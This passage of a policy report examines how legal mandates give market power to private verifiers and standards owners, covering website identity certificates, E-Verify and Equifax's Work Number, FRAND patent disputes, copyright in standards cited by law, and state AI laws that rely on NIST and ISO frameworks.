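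For the same reason, the law will do little for European authorities that wanted to bypass the root programs. Dikshit and colleagues, who sorted the dispute into nine arguments for the law and eleven against, find no support for the claim that either form of certificate would open up competition. They consider the separate certificate easier to adopt and think it would provide most of the expected benefits. They interviewed 15 experts but could not recruit anyone from the browser makers or the Commission. They knew of no official guidance on how browsers should display the identity, so a browser maker could comply with a label that few people notice.

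Several of their interviewees saw more use for qualified certificates in software than in the address bar. A company's systems could automatically check which legal entity they were dealing with, or a phone could show who was behind a QR code. Banks and payment firms already use the certificates to identify each other. These uses avoid the weakness of the green bar, which depended on shoppers noticing it.

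### Where the power ended up

Certificate authorities built the business and still verify websites, but browsers decide whether to accept their certificates. Dun & Bradstreet and FICO kept their customers because a rule or a large buyer named their product. Browser makers instead set requirements and accept any authority that meets them, so no authority can charge for being named in the rule. Browser makers can also remove an authority without asking anyone else to change a database or a form. Leaving DUNS was so expensive because it required those changes.

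Lock-in has moved from certificate authorities to browsers. A website operator can replace its certificate authority in minutes, but it can't opt out of Chrome's rules without losing Chrome's users. Operators pay the browser maker no fee, but they have to do the work of complying, such as automating renewals or replacing certificates when a browser stops trusting the authority that issued them. An operator that finds the rules too demanding has nobody to negotiate with and, outside the EU's narrow procedure, no regulator to complain to.

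Browser makers have some reason to use this power well. Users blame them when impostors get through and may switch if too many working sites are blocked, so browser makers' interests are fairly close to their users'. Their interests are further from those of small website operators, who have no vote in the Forum. Certificates for AI agents could lead to the same division of power, with the shop or platform that checks them having more say than the company that issues them.

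## E-Verify and the private services around it

E-Verify, the US government's online system for checking that a new employee may legally work, began as a voluntary government pilot under a 1996 immigration law, so it does not fit the vendor-first pattern. Most of the mandates came a decade or more later. No company owned the system at that point, so no company could raise its price. The Work Number, a database owned by the credit bureau Equifax, does a related job for benefit agencies but began as a private product. Comparing the two gives a rough idea of how much ownership matters.

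In 1986 Congress made it illegal to knowingly hire someone without permission to work. Employers had to examine each new employee's documents and complete Form I-9. The documents only had to look genuine, so forgers prospered. In 1994 a federal commission recommended a computerised registry built from Social Security and immigration records, according to Jenks's testimony to Congress (*Testimony of Rosemary Jenks*, 2025). Jenks works for a group that wants every employer to use E-Verify.

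The pilot began in November 1997, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Electronic Employment Eligibility Verification*. Congress meant it to end in 2001 but has extended it several times. Few employers volunteered at first. E-Verify's *History and Milestones* lists 522 employers in 2001 and 4,624 in 2005.

### How a check works

1. The worker and the employer complete the I-9. A passport or green card proves both identity and permission to work. A driver's licence proves only identity, so the worker must add something like a Social Security card.
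2. Within three working days of the hire, the employer enters the worker's details from the form on the E-Verify website.
3. The system compares them with Social Security records and, for noncitizens and some naturalised citizens, with those of the Department of Homeland Security (DHS). It confirms most workers almost instantly. For some documents it also displays a photo, which the employer compares with the one on the worker's card.
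4. If the records don't match, the system returns a "tentative nonconfirmation". The employer may have mistyped a number, the worker may have changed her name when she married, or she may have no permission to work. The employer must tell her about the mismatch.
5. A worker who contests the result has eight working days to contact the relevant agency, often in person. The employer may not dismiss her in the meantime.
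6. If the agency finds that she may work, the system confirms her. If not, or if she doesn't contest the mismatch, she receives a "final nonconfirmation". An employer who keeps her on must tell DHS, or the law will presume that it knowingly employed an unauthorised worker.

In return, employers that rely on an E-Verify result in good faith have a safe harbour from civil and criminal liability for doing so. But in 2025, after E-Verify cleared a police officer in Maine who lacked valid permission to work, a DHS spokesperson called the police department's reliance on the system "reckless", according to the Migration Policy Institute's *Employment Verification*.

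### From pilot to mandate

Arizona was the first state to make all employers use E-Verify, from January 2008. The number of participating employers nationwide rose from 24,560 in 2007 to 88,244 in 2008, though Arizona can't account for all of that increase. In 2009 the federal purchasing regulation began requiring contractors to use E-Verify. The rule generally covers contracts above $150,000 that last at least 120 days, and contractors must check existing employees assigned to the contract as well as new hires.

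The Supreme Court upheld Arizona's E-Verify law in 2011. By 2025, according to the Migration Policy Institute, ten states required E-Verify for all or most employers, and another 11 required it for public employers or contractors. California bars its state and local governments from requiring E-Verify, and Illinois sets conditions on its use. About 1.4 million employers had enrolled by mid-2025, between 14% and about 20% of all employers, depending on how one counts them.

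Jenks cites research by the economists Pia Orrenius and Madeline Zavodny, who found that state mandates reduce the number of unauthorised immigrants in a state, partly by diverting new arrivals to other states. Enforcement against employers has been light. Arizona has fined only three companies since its law took effect.

Members of every Congress since 1997 have proposed wider or universal use of E‑Verify, and every proposal has failed, including three bills introduced in 2025. Business groups have led the opposition, contrary to Stigler's theory that industries seek out their own regulation. State bills meet similar resistance. McConnell, Dellon and colleagues report in *E‑Verify* (2026) that dairy producers opposed Idaho's 2026 proposal to cover public employers and some contractors, and that a broader Florida bill failed.

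The Trump administration has instead begun enforcing the contractor rule more actively. In November 2026 GSA and DHS wrote to 1,579 contractors that might not be complying. Together they hold more than $53 billion in contracts, according to *Trump admin targets federal contractors with $53B in E-Verify crackdown* (Betz and Mizell 2026). Officials found them by comparing E-Verify's records with contracting data. The law firm Wiley explains in *E-Verify Enforcement* that the possible violations include leaving the government's contractor number or a tax number out of an E-Verify profile, so some of the 1,579 may have run every check and made only a clerical mistake. Those with letters dated 16 November have until 16 December to reply.

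### How often E-Verify is wrong

E-Verify can clear someone who has no right to work, or reject someone who does. *Findings of the E-Verify Program Evaluation* (2009), written for the government by the research company Westat, estimated how often each error occurred, using cases from September 2007 to June 2008. The system cleared about 54% of the unauthorised workers it checked, mainly because they had used another person's identity, according to FCW's *E-Verify fails to catch half of unauthorized workers, study reveals* (2010). It wrongly rejected fewer than 1% of authorised workers.

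In 2012, Westat completed the *Evaluation of the Accuracy of E-Verify Findings* for USCIS, the immigration agency that runs the system. It estimated that 6% of final nonconfirmations went to people who were allowed to work. In *USCIS Updates E-Verify Accuracy Statistics* (2019), the Bipartisan Policy Center warns against comparing that figure with the earlier ones. The 6% is a share of everyone the system rejected, most of whom were unauthorised, while the figure of under 1% is a share of all authorised workers.

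Speaking for the National Immigration Law Center, Hahn (2025) opposes expanding E-Verify and argues in *Statement of Jessie Hahn* that the 6% estimate is too low. Westat assumed that 70% of workers were properly notified of a mismatch. If fewer were, more authorised workers lost their jobs without a chance to object.

Errors are also more common for naturalised citizens. Hahn cites Westat's finding that, in spring 2008, 3.2% of them received a mismatch in error, against 0.1% of citizens born in the US. Often the Social Security records did not yet show the person's new citizenship. Immigration officials have since linked E-Verify to passport and naturalisation data, which Jenks says cut mismatches over citizenship status by about 39%.

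Nobody has published an independent evaluation since 2012, so the official figures are the only recent evidence. For fiscal year 2024, Jenks reports:

| Result | Workers |
|---|---|
| All checks | 43,495,876 |
| Mismatch, then confirmed | 72,121 |
| Mismatch, not contested | 234,660 |
| Mismatch, contested, then rejected | 7,323 |
| Mismatch, unresolved or in process | 414,966 |

E-Verify confirmed 98.3% of workers at once. Supporters often quote this rate, but it doesn't measure accuracy, because someone using a stolen identity also counts as confirmed.

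Of the mismatch cases that ended in either confirmation or a contested rejection, about 91% ended in confirmation. People who know they can't work legally have little reason to contest, so the figure can't be generalised to all mismatches. It does suggest that a worker who believes a mismatch is wrong should contest it. Jenks says the uncontested cases generally involve unauthorised workers. Hahn's point about notice makes that less certain, since a worker whose employer never told her about the mismatch would also be counted as uncontested.

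If Westat's 6% still held, about 14,500 of the roughly 242,000 workers who did not contest a mismatch, or contested it and lost, would have been wrongly rejected. Hahn accepts that error rates have fallen since Westat's study, so the true number may be lower. But the calculation leaves out the largest group, the unresolved cases, some of which employers closed when workers left. Their share of all checks grew from 0.95% in 2024 to 1.46% in the first half of fiscal 2025, although some of those cases were still in process.

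Identity fraud remains E-Verify's weakest point. The DHS Office of Inspector General (2021) found that the system still relied on employers to compare photos by eye. It recommended finding out whether E-Verify could obtain driver's licence photos, and the government's audit site still lists that recommendation as open. E-Verify can check a licence's details against the records of most states, but this does not detect someone using another person's real licence.

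### The companies that run the checks

E-Verify is free, but many employers pay for help with it. Software companies sell electronic I-9 forms that send the details to E-Verify, and other firms, called employer agents, submit cases for their clients. Background-screening companies offer the service alongside criminal-record checks. One of these companies, Truescreen, publishes a guide to E-Verify that cites the inspector general's criticisms. Equifax also sells I-9 services and maintains a table of state requirements that both Hahn and the Migration Policy Institute cite.

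These companies charge for convenience, such as storing the forms and following up on mismatches. Their fees are limited because employers can use the government's free website instead. Mortgage lenders, by contrast, had no free version of the FICO score.

Stricter enforcement may increase what employers will pay for compliance software. In *Request for ICE to Reconsider March 2026 Form I-9 Enforcement Policy Changes*, Shen (2026) objects on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce to new ICE rules that, Shen says, effectively remove employers' ten-day period for correcting clerical errors on the form. An employer that can no longer fix a mistake after an audit has more reason to buy software that prevents it.

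### The Work Number

The Work Number holds pay and employment records that employers and payroll companies supply. Equifax bought the business in 2007 and sells the information to lenders, landlords and government agencies. The agencies use it to check whether applicants for food aid or Medicaid, public health insurance for people on low incomes, earn too much to qualify. The law requires agencies to verify income. It doesn't name The Work Number, but checking a database is quicker than collecting payslips.

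Roughly half the states rely on Equifax, according to *Wyden, Warren, Sanders Launch Investigation into Credit Contractor's Scheme to Profit*, from the Office of Senator Ron Wyden. According to the senators' letter, as published by Capitol Releases, the price per query more than doubled over four years in Colorado (up 126%) and Kansas (up 120%). Connecticut's price rose by 69% and North Carolina's by 95%. These four rises are equivalent to compound annual increases of 14% to 23%.

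The Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services (CMS), the federal agency that runs Medicaid, signed a multiyear, $1.2 billion contract with Equifax in 2023. NationofChange's *Senators probe Equifax over plans to profit from Medicaid and SNAP* (2026) reports that the price of a query will rise from about $5 in the early 2020s to about $10 by 2028. States used the service more than CMS expected, and CMS made them pay a quarter of the cost. A state therefore pays only $2.50 for a $10 query, which gives it less reason to look for a cheaper source.

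The best evidence on market power comes from *Bad Credit*, in which the consultancy Fideres compared Equifax's 2024 prices in two pairs of states.

| | Rival suppliers present | Equifax the only supplier |
|---|---|---|
| High-volume states | New York, $6.71 | California, $13.70 |
| Lower-volume states | Washington, $6.44 | Connecticut, $16.92 |

The comparison covers only four states, and their contracts may differ in ways that affect the price. Still, the price gaps are large and consistent with competition lowering prices. A state making a million requests a year would pay about $7 million more at California's price than at New York's. At a 5% discount rate, permanently saving that much each year would justify spending up to $140 million once to switch.

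That calculation assumes the state could buy equally good data elsewhere. The senators allege that Equifax's contracts keep competitors from getting critical data. If they are right, the main barrier to leaving is Equifax's control of the records, which a state can't overcome by paying to convert its own systems. No court has decided the question on the evidence here, and a database can also become dominant simply because employers find it convenient to deal with one company. New York and Washington show that rivals can win some business.

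The St. Louis Housing Authority, a customer since 2019, sued Equifax over its price increases in 2024. Equifax replied that the contract gave it a "categorical right" to change prices with 30 days' notice. FICO's contracts with the bureaus had long prevented such increases.

### What the Medicaid work rule adds

A law passed in July 2025 requires many adults on Medicaid to work or volunteer at least 80 hours a month, or study at least half-time, starting on 1 January 2027. The requirement applies in 43 states, counting the District of Columbia, according to the Georgetown Center for Children and Families' *Tracking Implementation of H.R. 1 Medicaid Work Reporting Requirements* (2026). In November 2026 CMS told states that they could wait until July before removing anyone for failing to meet it.

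Nebraska began enforcing the rule early, in May 2026. More than nine in ten people who were subject to it and due for renewal in July and August qualified, but the state refused to renew coverage for 533 people. Only 43 of them had failed to meet the requirement, according to MPR News' *U.S. gives states 6 more months to remove people from Medicaid* (2026). Most of the others had not shown that they were working or exempt. An automatic match with payroll records could have spared some of them the paperwork, so the strongest criticism of the rule, that people lose coverage over paperwork, also gives states a reason to buy more data.

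CMS has not chosen a supplier for the states. The vendors listed in its *Pledges from Medicaid Tech Companies* include Equifax, Experian and the smaller firm Argyle, but CMS says that the list is not an endorsement. The timetable still favours incumbents. KFF's *An Early Look at Policy Decisions as States Get Ready* reports that most states plan to use existing vendors to change their systems because hiring new ones takes too long. The postponement came only seven weeks before the start date, probably too late for many states to switch vendors. Equifax's gains may not last, though, because the Democrats who take control of Congress in January want to roll back the rule.

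### Price, data, errors and exit

Public ownership most clearly affected price and data rights. Employers pay nothing for E-Verify checks, whether they use the system voluntarily or because the law requires it, and taxpayers cover the running costs. The government can also reuse the records, as it did in November 2026 when it searched for contractors that had not complied. When an agency queries The Work Number, it gets an answer about one person, while Equifax keeps the database and sets the terms for selling the data.

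E-Verify is no better at correcting errors. A worker can look herself up before applying for a job and can contest a mismatch, but she has no formal appeal after a final nonconfirmation. According to Hahn, a worker may have to file Privacy Act requests just to find out which record is wrong. The legal right to dispute a credit report also covers The Work Number. In January 2025 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau fined Equifax $15 million for failing to investigate credit report disputes properly, though this is only indirect evidence of how it handles disputes over payroll records. A Medicaid applicant with a wrong payroll record can usually offer payslips instead, whereas an employer is expected to dismiss a worker who receives a final nonconfirmation.

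Employers required to use E-Verify have no rival system to switch to. They face a risk of interruptions rather than higher prices. A government shutdown took the system offline from 1 to 9 October 2025, and it was also offline throughout the 2018–19 shutdown.

A benefit agency can legally stop using The Work Number, but it needs another source of recent pay records. The federal government is urging states to use data from other government departments. State unemployment offices already collect wage reports from employers every quarter, though these can be months old and most do not record hours worked. More frequent reports that included hours would give agencies a public alternative, but employers would have to do the extra reporting.

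## Patents and copyright in standards that the law requires

Equifax can charge for The Work Number because it holds records that few others have. The owner of a patent or copyright can charge because others need permission to use the invention or copy the text. Both rights can apply to standards, which are agreed technical specifications such as the one that lets any laptop connect to any Wi-Fi router. Private bodies write many standards, and lawmakers often cite them.

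A patent is essential to a standard when nobody can follow the standard without using the patented invention. The engineers who wrote the standard may have had an equally good alternative, but once the standard requires the patented method, every manufacturer that follows it needs a licence from the patent's owner.

### How a standard raises a patent's price

Suppose engineers are choosing between two methods for a new standard. Method A is worth 10 cents more per unit than method B, which anyone can use for free. Before they choose, no manufacturer would pay more than 10 cents per unit for A.

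The engineers choose A, and manufacturers design their products around it. Switching to B would now cost $5 a unit, perhaps because a $5 million redesign has to be spread over a million units. A manufacturer that switched would also lose A's 10-cent advantage, so A's owner can charge up to $5.10. Only 10 cents of that price is for the invention's advantage over B. Charging the other $5, which is the manufacturer's switching cost, is known as hold-up.

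The maximum royalty can be higher, because a manufacturer usually can't switch to another method alone. A laptop that used a different method might not connect to anyone's router. If a law requires the standard, a manufacturer can avoid the patent only by leaving the market.

Hold-up gets worse when a standard contains many patents. If twenty owners each asked for 2.25% of a product's price, the royalties would total 45%. Courts call this royalty stacking. One list of patents essential to H.264, a video compression standard, had more than 2,400 entries.

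California created the same problem by regulation when it adopted rules for cleaner gasoline in the early 1990s. State officials drew on research by the oil company Unocal, which had applied for a patent covering much of the fuel that would comply. Refiners rebuilt their plants, Unocal sued them, and in 1997 a jury set a royalty of 5.75 cents a gallon. The FTC alleged in 2003 that Unocal had led the state to believe the company's research was free for anyone to use. The case ended in 2005, when Unocal agreed to stop enforcing the patents as part of its takeover by Chevron. If the allegation was right, Unocal came much closer than Dun & Bradstreet to meeting Carpenter and Moss's test for capture, because it misled the regulator while the state was writing the rule.

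Patent owners have the opposite complaint, known as hold-out. A manufacturer can read a published standard, use the invention and wait for the owner to sue. In the example, a company making a million units a year would owe $100,000 a year at the fair price of 10 cents per unit, which may be less than a lawsuit would cost the owner. If the court orders the company to pay only that price, the company has lost little by waiting. It can even gain where claims expire after six years, because an owner who sues after ten recovers only $600,000 of the $1 million owed.

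An injunction, which is a court order to stop selling the product, makes waiting much riskier. But the threat of an injunction also lets an owner ask for $5.10, so much of the legal argument is about when an owner may get one.

### The FRAND promise

Before they finish a standard, standards bodies try to prevent hold-up by asking patent owners to commit to licensing terms. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a UN agency, lets a patent owner license the patent free, promise to license it on fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory (FRAND) terms, or refuse. If the owner refuses, the ITU's policy is to keep the patented method out of the standard. American courts usually leave out "fair" and call FRAND terms RAND.

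A patent owner's promise to license on reasonable terms does not include a price. The U.S. District Court for the Western District of Washington's *Microsoft Corp. v. Motorola, Inc.* (2013) records that neither the ITU nor the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), which wrote the Wi-Fi standard, defines "reasonable". Many standards bodies forbid their members to discuss licence terms, for fear of breaking antitrust law. The engineers often don't know whether the methods they are considering are patented. So the parties settle the price after manufacturers have lost the alternatives they had when the owner made its promise.

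The standards bodies do not enforce the promise either, so manufacturers have to. The Washington court held that the promise is a contract between the patent owner and the standards body, and that any company using the standard can sue to enforce it. In July 2026, the UK Supreme Court let the carmaker Tesla start a similar case against Avanci, which licenses the 5G patents of more than sixty companies as a package. According to Solicitors Journal's *Tesla v InterDigital*, companies that license patents this way can face these claims even if they made no promise to a standards body themselves. The Supreme Court decided only that Tesla's complaint about the price had a real prospect of success.

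### What Motorola asked for and what the court set

In two letters in October 2010, Motorola offered Microsoft licences to two groups of patents, one essential to Wi-Fi and the other to H.264. For each group, it asked for 2.25% of the price of each finished product. The royalties on a $200 console would have been $4.50 per group, or $9 in total. Microsoft sued for breach of Motorola's FRAND promise eleven days after the second letter, and Judge James Robart set the rates in April 2013.

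| Patents | Motorola's demand on a $200 console | Court's rate | Court's reasonable range |
|---|---|---|---|
| H.264 video | $4.50 | 0.555 cents | 0.555 to 16.389 cents |
| Wi-Fi | $4.50 | 3.471 cents | 0.8 to 19.5 cents |

On that console, Motorola asked for about 220 times what the court allowed. The gap in total payments depends on whose figures one uses. According to Redmond Channel Partner (2013), Microsoft put the demand at $4 billion, while Motorola calculated $137 million a year for video and between $36 million and $54 million for Wi-Fi. JD Supra reports that Microsoft said afterwards it would owe about $1.8 million a year under the court's rates. Even by Motorola's figures, its demand was roughly 100 times that amount.

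Robart reached his rates by imagining the deal the two companies would have struck if both had kept the FRAND promise in mind.

1. He asked how much each of Motorola's patents added to the standard, given the alternatives, and how much the standard mattered to Microsoft's products.
2. He looked at Motorola's existing licences, some at or near 2.25%, and gave them little or no weight. Some had settled lawsuits, and others bundled in different patents.
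3. He turned to patent pools, in which several owners license their patents together for one fee. Pool members also get licences to one another's patents, so they accept lower fees than they would alone. To allow for this, he multiplied the pool rates by three. For video, 0.185 cents became 0.555.

Microsoft wanted the court to calculate what each patent added over the next-best method, the 10 cents in the earlier example. Robart thought this was the right thing to consider but too hard to calculate directly, because removing one patented method from a standard may change how the rest of it works, and because users value different things. The top of his video range is about 30 times the bottom, which reflects that difficulty.

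Robart had ruled that a patent owner could open with an offer above the FRAND rate without breaking its promise, provided it made the offer in good faith. Motorola's bigger mistake was to seek injunctions. A German court granted one. Robart barred Motorola from enforcing it, but Microsoft had already moved its European distribution centre from Germany to the Netherlands. A jury awarded Microsoft $14.52 million, including $11.49 million for the move and the rest for legal costs. The federal appeals court for the western states upheld the verdict in 2015. The court reasoned that a licence at the FRAND rate would have compensated Motorola fully, so jurors could infer that it wanted the injunctions as leverage. WIPO, the UN's intellectual property agency, has published the opinion.

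### Where the UK, the EU, the US and China stand

English courts can set the terms of a worldwide licence, which makes London an important place to litigate FRAND disputes. Optis, an American patent owner, sued Apple there in 2019 over patents it says are essential to 4G. In 2023 the High Court set a payment of $56.43 million. RPX's *UK Court of Appeal Issues $502M FRAND Judgment in Optis Case* (2025) explains that the judge had used a method neither side proposed. The Court of Appeal raised the sum to $502 million. At that rate, royalties for all 4G patents would come to about $40 a device, according to Linklaters' *FRAND at the UK Supreme Court* (2026).

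The Supreme Court set aside both awards on 2 December 2026 (McDermott, *UK Supreme Court Sets Aside Award in Optis v. Apple*, 2026). It found that the Court of Appeal had wrongly relied on a licence between Optis and Google. It also held that a patent owner isn't entitled to the top of a range of FRAND rates, and that courts setting FRAND terms should not disregard the time limit for bringing claims, usually six years. The High Court must start again, an outcome Lord Leggatt called "unappealing", according to Claims Journal's *Apple Wins UK Court Ruling Overturning $502M Patent License Award to Optis* (2026).

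The ruling on time limits favours manufacturers that wait, as in the hold-out example. Apple still has no final bill seven years after Optis sued, as owners will point out, but the delay is weak evidence of bad faith. Two courts put the fair rate at $56 million and $502 million, and a company can hardly pay a fair rate promptly when courts disagree that much about it.

The European Commission proposed a regulation in 2023 that would have created a public register of essential patents. It would also have required the two sides in most disputes to go through conciliation at the EU's intellectual property office before a court could decide the case. The European Parliament backed it in February 2024 by 454 votes to 83. National governments, meeting in the Council, never adopted a position, and in February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect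 of agreement.

Two months later, the industry commissioner, Stéphane Séjourné, gave lawmakers a different reason, saying the withdrawal was meant to push the Council into taking a position, Euronews' *EU Commission withdrew patent file to push for agreement, says industry chief* (2025) reports. In May nine governments, including Germany, France and Italy, asked to continue the discussions, according to the European Parliament's *Standard essential patents (SEP) regulation*. The Commission withdrew the proposal anyway, and patent owners such as Nokia welcomed the decision. Parliament has asked the EU Court of Justice to annul the withdrawal, arguing that the Commission had no legitimate grounds to end the procedure. Its members voted 334 to 294 in November 2025 to pursue the case, so the proposal had lost much of its earlier support.

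Without the regulation, the main EU rule comes from the Court of Justice's 2015 judgment in *Huawei v ZTE*. A patent owner that has promised to license on FRAND terms must warn the manufacturer and make a written offer before seeking an injunction. The manufacturer must then respond promptly and seriously or risk an injunction. National courts and the newer Unified Patent Court apply this test, and no public body checks the price beforehand.

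US courts, following the Microsoft case, treat FRAND mainly as a matter of contract. Federal agencies have changed their position on injunctions several times. The Justice Department, the patent office and NIST withdrew their joint policy in June 2022 without replacing it.

Chinese courts also set worldwide rates, and the Supreme People's Court confirmed in 2021 that they could. Some even threatened patent owners with daily fines for suing abroad, a tactic similar to Robart's American order against enforcing the German injunction. The EU challenged these threats at the World Trade Organization and largely won in July 2025. It had filed a second complaint that January, over Chinese courts setting worldwide rates without both sides' consent. Until governments agree on which court decides, each side has a reason to sue first in the country whose courts it expects to favor it.

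### How common hold-up is

The theory behind hold-up is sound, and Motorola's case shows that a large company may try it, but it is harder to establish how often it succeeds. In 2014 an Intel executive, Ann Armstrong, and two lawyers, Joseph Mueller and Timothy Syrett, added up the royalties that patent owners could seek on a $400 smartphone. The total was more than $120, close to the cost of the phone's components. Intel pays such royalties, so it had an interest in a high total, and both lawyers later represented it in the Microsoft appeal.

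Most of those demands were opening positions. The economists Alexander Galetovic, Stephen Haber and Lew Zaretzki estimated that patent owners collected about 3.4% of the value of mobile phones sold in 2016, or about $14 on a $400 phone. The difference between demands and payments suggests that bargaining and FRAND promises reduced most demands. But payments would also be low if many manufacturers were holding out, and the estimate leaves out the value of licences that companies swap in place of some royalties.

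Galetovic and Haber, with Ross Levine, ran a broader test in 2015. If hold-up were slowing whole industries, the quality-adjusted prices of products that rely on essential patents should fall more slowly than those of similar products. Instead, they found that these prices had fallen faster than any others in the American economy. This is the best evidence that hold-up has not seriously damaged electronics as a whole. It can't show how much further prices would have fallen with lower royalties, because better chips would have made phones and computers cheaper either way.

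Even if hold-up is rare, a regulator may want protection against it. One Unocal patent family affected a whole state's gasoline, and officials did not know about it when they wrote the rule. They could have asked every company that contributed research to disclose its patent applications and promise a licence.

### Who may copy a standard that is law

When a law incorporates a standard by reference, people who can be penalized for breaking it, such as builders, often have to buy the text from the private body that wrote it. ASTM International, an American non-profit that publishes standards for steel and thousands of other products, earns about 70% of its revenue from selling standards.

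Public.Resource.Org, a small non-profit that publishes legal materials, posted hundreds of standards incorporated into law online. ASTM and two other standards bodies sued in 2013. The trial court at first ordered the group to stop, but the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. sent the case back. In September 2023, the appeals court ruled that posting 184 of them was fair use, the American rule that permits some copying without the owner's consent. The judges reasoned that Public.Resource.Org publishes the standards to tell people what the law is, which differs from ASTM's purpose of spreading good engineering practice.

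The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Third Circuit's *American Society for Testing & Materials v. UpCodes, Inc.* (2026) extended that reasoning to a for-profit company and to standards that the law cites only indirectly. UpCodes lets anyone read building codes free and sells extra tools to subscribers. No legislature had directly cited the ten ASTM standards in dispute, but Philadelphia had adopted a model building code that cited them. The court thought UpCodes would probably win, though it was deciding only whether to order the company to stop publishing the standards while the lawsuit continued.

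The hardest question was how much free copies hurt ASTM's sales, and the court found the evidence equivocal, according to the Stanford Copyright and Fair Use Center's *American Society for Testing & Materials v. UPCODES Inc*. UpCodes posts only the edition that the law cites. ASTM had since updated nine of the ten standards, so engineers who wanted current practice still had a reason to buy the new editions. Sales would be less protected if the edition cited in law were also the newest. The Copyright Alliance's *ASTM v. UpCodes is a Troubling Misapplication of Warhol’s Transformative Use Clarifications* objects that the court confused UpCodes' stated mission with the purpose of its copying. The objection has some force, because builders mostly want to know how to comply, whether they consult ASTM's version or UpCodes'. But the court's distinction between the two organizations' purposes is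 the only one that lets people read the law free without ending copyright in standards.

The EU reached a similar result in a different way. European standards bodies write harmonised standards at the Commission's request, and manufacturers that follow them are presumed to comply with EU law. Public.Resource.Org and an Irish group, Right to Know, asked the Commission for four of these standards on toy safety, and it refused. On 5 March 2024 the EU Court of Justice annulled the refusal. It held that the standards form part of EU law because of their legal effects, so the public interest in disclosing them outweighed the owners' commercial interests, as IPPT's *Toy safety standards part of EU law* (2024) explains.

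CEN and CENELEC, two of the bodies that write these standards, stressed the same day in *Copyright protection of Harmonized Standards not in question* (2024) that the court had left their copyright unchanged. They were right, because the judgment gives people a right to get the text from the Commission, which is narrower than a right to republish it as UpCodes does. Even so, the two main international standards bodies, whose work many European standards adopt, sued the Commission later in 2024 over the release of such texts. The judgment will also matter for the harmonised standards that are to support the EU's AI law.

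American standards bodies have asked Congress to pass the Pro Codes Act, which would let them keep copyright in a standard after a law cites it, as long as they let people read it free online. In July 2024 the bill won a majority in the House of Representatives but fell short of the two-thirds it needed under a fast-track procedure. It would address the complaint that people can't read the law, but it wouldn't help someone who wants to search, copy or compare many standards at once.

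If sales do fall, standards bodies will need other income. They could charge more to the companies whose engineers sit on their committees, but that would favour large firms and make capture easier. Public funding would avoid this, but taxpayers would pay for it.

### Patent, text, and mark or test

A standards body, or a company that contributes to one, can earn money from a legal duty in three separate ways.

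| What the owner controls | Who pays, and when | What limits the price |
|---|---|---|
| Patent on the method | Manufacturers, usually for every unit until the patent expires | The FRAND promise, if the owner made one |
| Copyright in the text | Readers, for each copy or subscription | Fair use in the US, access rights in the EU |
| Mark or test that proves compliance | Anyone who must show compliance, often for each product or year | Rival testers, if the rule accepts them |

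Resolving one of these disputes doesn't settle the others. A manufacturer may read a standard free on UpCodes but still owe a royalty for the method it describes and have to pay a laboratory to test the product. A regulator that secures only free access to the text leaves manufacturers with the two larger costs. A licence for an AI agent protocol can leave a similar gap if it covers the text but not the patents.

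Patents are the hardest of the three to avoid because they cover the method itself, no matter who writes the text or runs the test. Testing is the easiest to open to competition. American workplace safety rules once named two private organisations, Underwriters Laboratories and Factory Mutual, as approved testers for certain equipment. In 1988 the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) replaced the names with a category, the "nationally recognized testing laboratory". The SEC uses a very similar label for rating agencies, but OSHA, unlike the SEC, put its criteria in the rule from the start, so other laboratories could apply.

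## AI laws that rely on privately written standards

AI law now uses a label similar to the "nationally recognized" one that the SEC and OSHA used. Texas gives companies a defence if they follow NIST's AI risk framework or "another nationally or internationally recognized" one. *Incentives or Obligations?*, Fryc's survey for the Future of Privacy Forum, finds that most state bills with such wording leave open who decides which frameworks qualify.

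The two documents that come up most often are NIST's AI Risk Management Framework and ISO/IEC 42001, both from 2023. The NIST framework is voluntary guidance on finding, measuring and managing the risks of an AI system. ISO/IEC 42001, which two international standards bodies issued, sets requirements for how a company manages its AI. A company can pay an outside auditor to certify that it meets the ISO standard, but NIST offers no certificate.

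### What a company gains by following a framework

If a state sues a company over software that screens job applicants unfairly, an affirmative defence can let the company escape liability even if the state proves a violation, but the company has to prove that it qualifies. The Texas defence, in force since January 2026, applies only if the company substantially complied with the framework and found the violation through its own internal review.

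A presumption applies earlier, when the court decides whether the company broke the law at all. If the company shows that it followed the framework, the court assumes it obeyed the law until the state proves otherwise. A Washington bill, HB 2157, would create a presumption for companies that follow NIST's framework or ISO/IEC 42001.

Courts can also treat compliance as one factor among many without a new law, because judges in negligence cases already accept industry standards as evidence of reasonable care. Following a standard can suggest good faith, which makes punitive damages less likely. But Fryc lists exceptions, including a manufacturer that met industry standards while resisting safer designs to save money.

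Colorado's 2024 AI Act relied most heavily on outside standards. It required companies that use high-risk systems to run a risk programme in line with NIST's framework, ISO/IEC 42001 or an equivalent, and gave them a legal defence if they did. The legislature repealed and replaced the Act on 14 May 2026, before it took effect, according to LawFuel's *Colorado’s AI Act Is Dead. Long Live Colorado’s AI Act* (2026). The working group that drafted revisions had removed the references to outside standards. The new law applies from 1 January 2027. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) asks on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce for at least another year, because the final rules will be published only shortly before that date.

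| State law | What the company must follow or publish | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Texas, HB 149 | NIST's framework or a recognised equivalent, in return for a defence | In force |
| Montana, SB 212 | A risk framework that considers outside standards, for AI in critical infrastructure | Enacted |
| Colorado, SB 205 | NIST, ISO or an equivalent, as both a duty and a defence | Repealed |
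| California, SB 53 | The developer's own safety framework | In force |
| New York, RAISE Act | The developer's own safety framework | Applies from 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois, SB 315 | The developer's own safety framework, with a yearly outside audit | Enacted |

President Trump warned states in December 2025 not to regulate AI. Six months later, they were increasingly regulating it, according to the Associated Press' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations. Some are forging ahead* (2026).

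### A free framework and a sold one

Anyone can read NIST's framework for free, but Hadfield and Clark paid about $2,500 for the 14 AI standards that ISO had produced by summer 2022, or nearly $180 each. The licence forbade them to copy or share the texts. The price is small for a bank but an obstacle for a job applicant who wants to know what requirements an employer's software had to meet.

ISO has little power over price as long as a law accepts both documents, because a company can use the free one. FICO faced no such limit, since Fannie and Freddie accepted only its score. Companies without ISO's certificate could still lose business if large customers start asking for it, even if the law doesn't require it.

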